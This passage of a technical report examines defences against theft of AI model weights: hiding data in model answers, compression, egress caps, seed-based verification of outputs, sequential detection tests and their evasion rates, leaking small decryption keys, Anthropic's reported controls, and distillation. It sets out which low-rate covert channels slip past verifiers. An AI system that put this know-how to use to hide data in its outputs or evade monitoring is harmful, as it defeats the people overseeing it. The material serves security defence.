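A cap that looked comfortable at 1 TB may therefore leave the developer less than two weeks.

### The estimate for a hosted model

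Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights through the answers of a public service. The attacker has taken over the server and collects the answers through fake user accounts. The time in days is:

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits and c the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N the number of fake accounts, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The researchers allowed up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of up to a tenth. With those upper limits, the formula gives:

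| What an average user receives | Uncompressed | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

Brown and colleagues' main claim, that compression cuts the time needed to steal the weights from months to days, applies to a service that produces images. For a text service, stealing even the compressed weights would take about half a year. The researchers suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so that its outgoing traffic stays as small as text.

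The attacker also has to remain undetected. If the developer has a probability p of detecting the theft on any given day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues assume p is 0.1 percent, which gives the compressed text theft an 83 percent chance of success, compared with 0.2 percent without compression. If the developer could raise p to 1 percent, the 83 percent chance would fall to about 15 percent.

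Researchers tried three changes to the weights themselves. Training the model to be harder to compress raised the attacker's cost by only 3 to 10 percent. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, but an attacker can partly undo this with standard mathematics. The most promising change was a hidden 128-bit watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. It takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training, but the researchers didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

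In the 1 TB example, the developer could watermark each customer's copy differently and use the mark in a leaked model to identify whose copy it was. A watermark can't stop the theft itself.

### Checking answers against the model

Defenders can also make it harder to hide data in the answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked. An attacker who hides data has to pick different tokens at least some of the time.

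Rinberg and colleagues propose a gateway that logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server then recalculates a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished text in one pass instead of token by token. If checking takes a fifth as much computation per token, checking a tenth of the traffic adds about 2 percent to the total.

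Honest servers don't reproduce their answers exactly, though. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result, and GPUs change the order with the workload. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one the server picks. About 2 percent of tokens in the experiments were open to such changes, and an attacker can hide data in those choices.

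Rinberg and colleagues score how plausible each token is, given the seed and normal rounding differences. They count a token as suspicious if its score is too low, and as dangerous if it is also far down the model's ranking of candidates. They calculate the most data an attacker could send using only tokens the verifier would accept. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, this was less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could otherwise carry, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200.

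In the example, the time to move the weights out would rise from 1.6 years to more than 300 years, or from 72 days to about 40 years if the weights were compressed to 125 GB. In the paper's own example, a 1 TB model with 1000 "Gb" of traffic a day, the time rises from about one day to more than 200 days, which is correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes.

For this result, the paper reports a false-alarm rate below 10^-2, or 1 percent, in the abstract but 10^-2 percent in the introduction. At 10,000 tokens a second, the first would mean up to 100 false alarms every second and the second about one. Either rate would produce too many to investigate by hand, so the developer has to combine the evidence from many tokens before acting. Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to each developer.

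The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier and the log are trustworthy.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will check.
- Every outgoing message answers a logged prompt.
- There are no side channels and no physical theft.

### False alarms and slow leaks

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests the simplest way to use the 2025 rule, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, on harmless streams of 250 answers from four models. The alarm went off on every stream for three of the models and on at least 98 percent of streams for the fourth.

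Their replacement judges whole answers. For each one, the verifier records whether the server returned an unexpected token at a point where the two leading candidates weren't close. Rounding rarely explains such a mismatch. The evidence starts at 1, and after answer j the verifier multiplies it by:

E_j = 1 + λ_j (A_j − q)

A_j is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The value q is a cautious upper estimate of how often harmless answers contain a mismatch, taken from a period when the server was known to be clean. The weight λ_j is never negative and depends only on earlier answers. The test averages seven versions of this calculation that define "close" differently.

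On harmless traffic, the expected value of each factor is at most 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the evidence has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. The risk that q is too low adds at most another 0.5 percent, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent. No harmless stream triggered an alarm in the experiments.

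How well the new test detects theft depends on whether the attacker knows the seed. The table shows the share of 1,000 resampled attack streams that the test detected within 250 answers.

| Model | Attacker without the seed | Attacker with the seed, fastest leak tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 percent | 100 percent, at 0.036 bits per token |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 percent | 100 percent, at 0.047 bits per token |
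| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100 percent | 1.7 percent, at 0.046 bits per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 percent | 0 percent, at 0.030 bits per token |

The last two models use only some of their weights for each token, and their harmless answers contain more mismatches, which makes an attack easier to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to tell whether this design causes the extra mismatches.

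An attacker who has taken over the inference server would normally know the seed, so the right-hand column is the one to plan for. The developer can make the seed harder to get by choosing tokens on a separate, isolated machine and keeping the seed there.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test covered 250 answers, or about 70,000 tokens, which is only seven seconds of the example's traffic. More traffic would help only if the leak pushes mismatches above q, because the evidence doesn't grow below that level. A larger sample of clean answers would allow a lower q.

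Even the leaks that got through are far too slow for bulk theft. At 0.046 bits per token and 10,000 tokens a second, sending 125 GB would take about 68 years.

### A key is small enough to leak

The same channel is fast enough to leak a small secret. At 0.030 bits per token, the 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys, and the test never raised an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that such low rates may slow bulk theft but don't protect small secrets.

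An attacker who already has the encrypted files needs only the data key to decrypt the weights. Because the key is so small, a cap on outbound data that would delay the theft of the weights by 93 days would delay the theft of the key by a fraction of a second.

The approved image should erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, so that an attacker who breaks in later can't find the key.

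### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. If the system detects unusual bandwidth use, it can block the traffic. Egress limits were one of more than 100 security controls that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had borrowed many of these controls from other security-conscious organizations but considered egress limits more unusual and experimental.

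Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" when it announced them in May 2025. It expected them to become tight enough over time that an attacker would find it very hard to move the weights out undetected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. The limits had not reached that point, and Anthropic published no figures for them. To set them up, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

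Anthropic's protections target criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not state-sponsored attackers who target the company specifically. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have equivalent controls. It lists several, such as audit logs and approval by more than one person, but not egress limits.

Anthropic has since reported progress in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had run workloads in prototype isolated environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to deploy inference systems in such environments "in the near future".

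The October update also describes a prototype that runs on production traffic and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. The two verification papers, both co-authored by Keri Warr of Anthropic, use the same approach. Anthropic has published no detection or false-alarm rates for the prototype. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one harmless fault. A signature shows that nobody changed an answer after signing, but if the signing key is on the inference server, an attacker there can sign altered answers.

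The roadmap doesn't mention egress limits. Anthropic removes details from the public version partly to avoid informing attackers, so the omission doesn't mean Anthropic has dropped the limits.

### Who enforces the cap

An egress limit works only if the attacker can't switch it off. The developer could put a firewall rule in the approved guest image, where the measurement covers it. That would restrain an attacker who controls only the inference server's process, but one who takes over the guest's kernel can delete the rule.

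The host is in one respect a better place for the cap, because it relays all the guest's network traffic and can count the bytes without being able to read them. In a cloud data center, a cap on the host stops an outsider who broke into the guest through a malicious prompt, as long as the outsider hasn't also compromised the host. But the developer then relies on the host's operator to enforce it, and the key gate is meant to keep that operator away from the weights.

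The strongest option is to route every connection out of the building, including backups and remote maintenance, through a separate network device that neither the guest nor the host can configure. Even a compromised server can then send out only what the device allows. A developer can do this in its own data center, with a different team in charge of the device.

None of this works against a customer who attacks its own servers. The customer can move a cable or reconfigure the device. Once it has broken into the guest, it doesn't need the network, because the guest can write to the memory it shares with the host. At an illustrative 10 GB per second, the guest could copy the whole terabyte to the host in 100 seconds, and the host could save it on a disk in the same room.

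In the 1 TB example, a cap on outbound traffic protects the weights from outsiders only if the customer enforces it, and it can't protect them from the customer. The developer can require a cap in the contract, but would have to inspect the site to know whether the customer applies it. If the developer supplies the servers in sealed cases, the device that limits traffic should be inside the case too, but the shared memory would remain a problem.

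Verifying answers presents a similar problem. The verifier needs the prompts, which the customer may have wanted to keep on site, and a second copy of the model to check the answers against. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the verifier could run in an attested environment, but on the customer's premises that environment would be exposed to the same physical attacks as the first.

### Distillation

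Egress limits and verification don't affect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. Distillation doesn't require the weights, the key or access to the server. The answers are genuine model outputs, so the verifier accepts them, and any cap that allows the service's normal traffic lets them through.

Ten million answers of 500 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens, or 10 GB at 2 bytes per token. A group of accounts receiving a tenth of the example's 10,000 tokens a second would collect them in about 58 days, without any data hidden in the text.

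Brown and colleagues note that models trained this way typically perform significantly worse than the original. They also cite work from 2024 that recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface, so ordinary access can reveal a small part of the weights.

A developer that hosts its own model can limit how much each account receives and look for groups of accounts that seem to be collecting training data. According to rud.is (2026), a commentator's reading of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic changed both its distillation defenses and its appendix on weight security because of growing cyber capabilities. In the 1 TB example, the customer can query the model as much as its hardware allows, and only the contract can forbid the customer to train on the answers.
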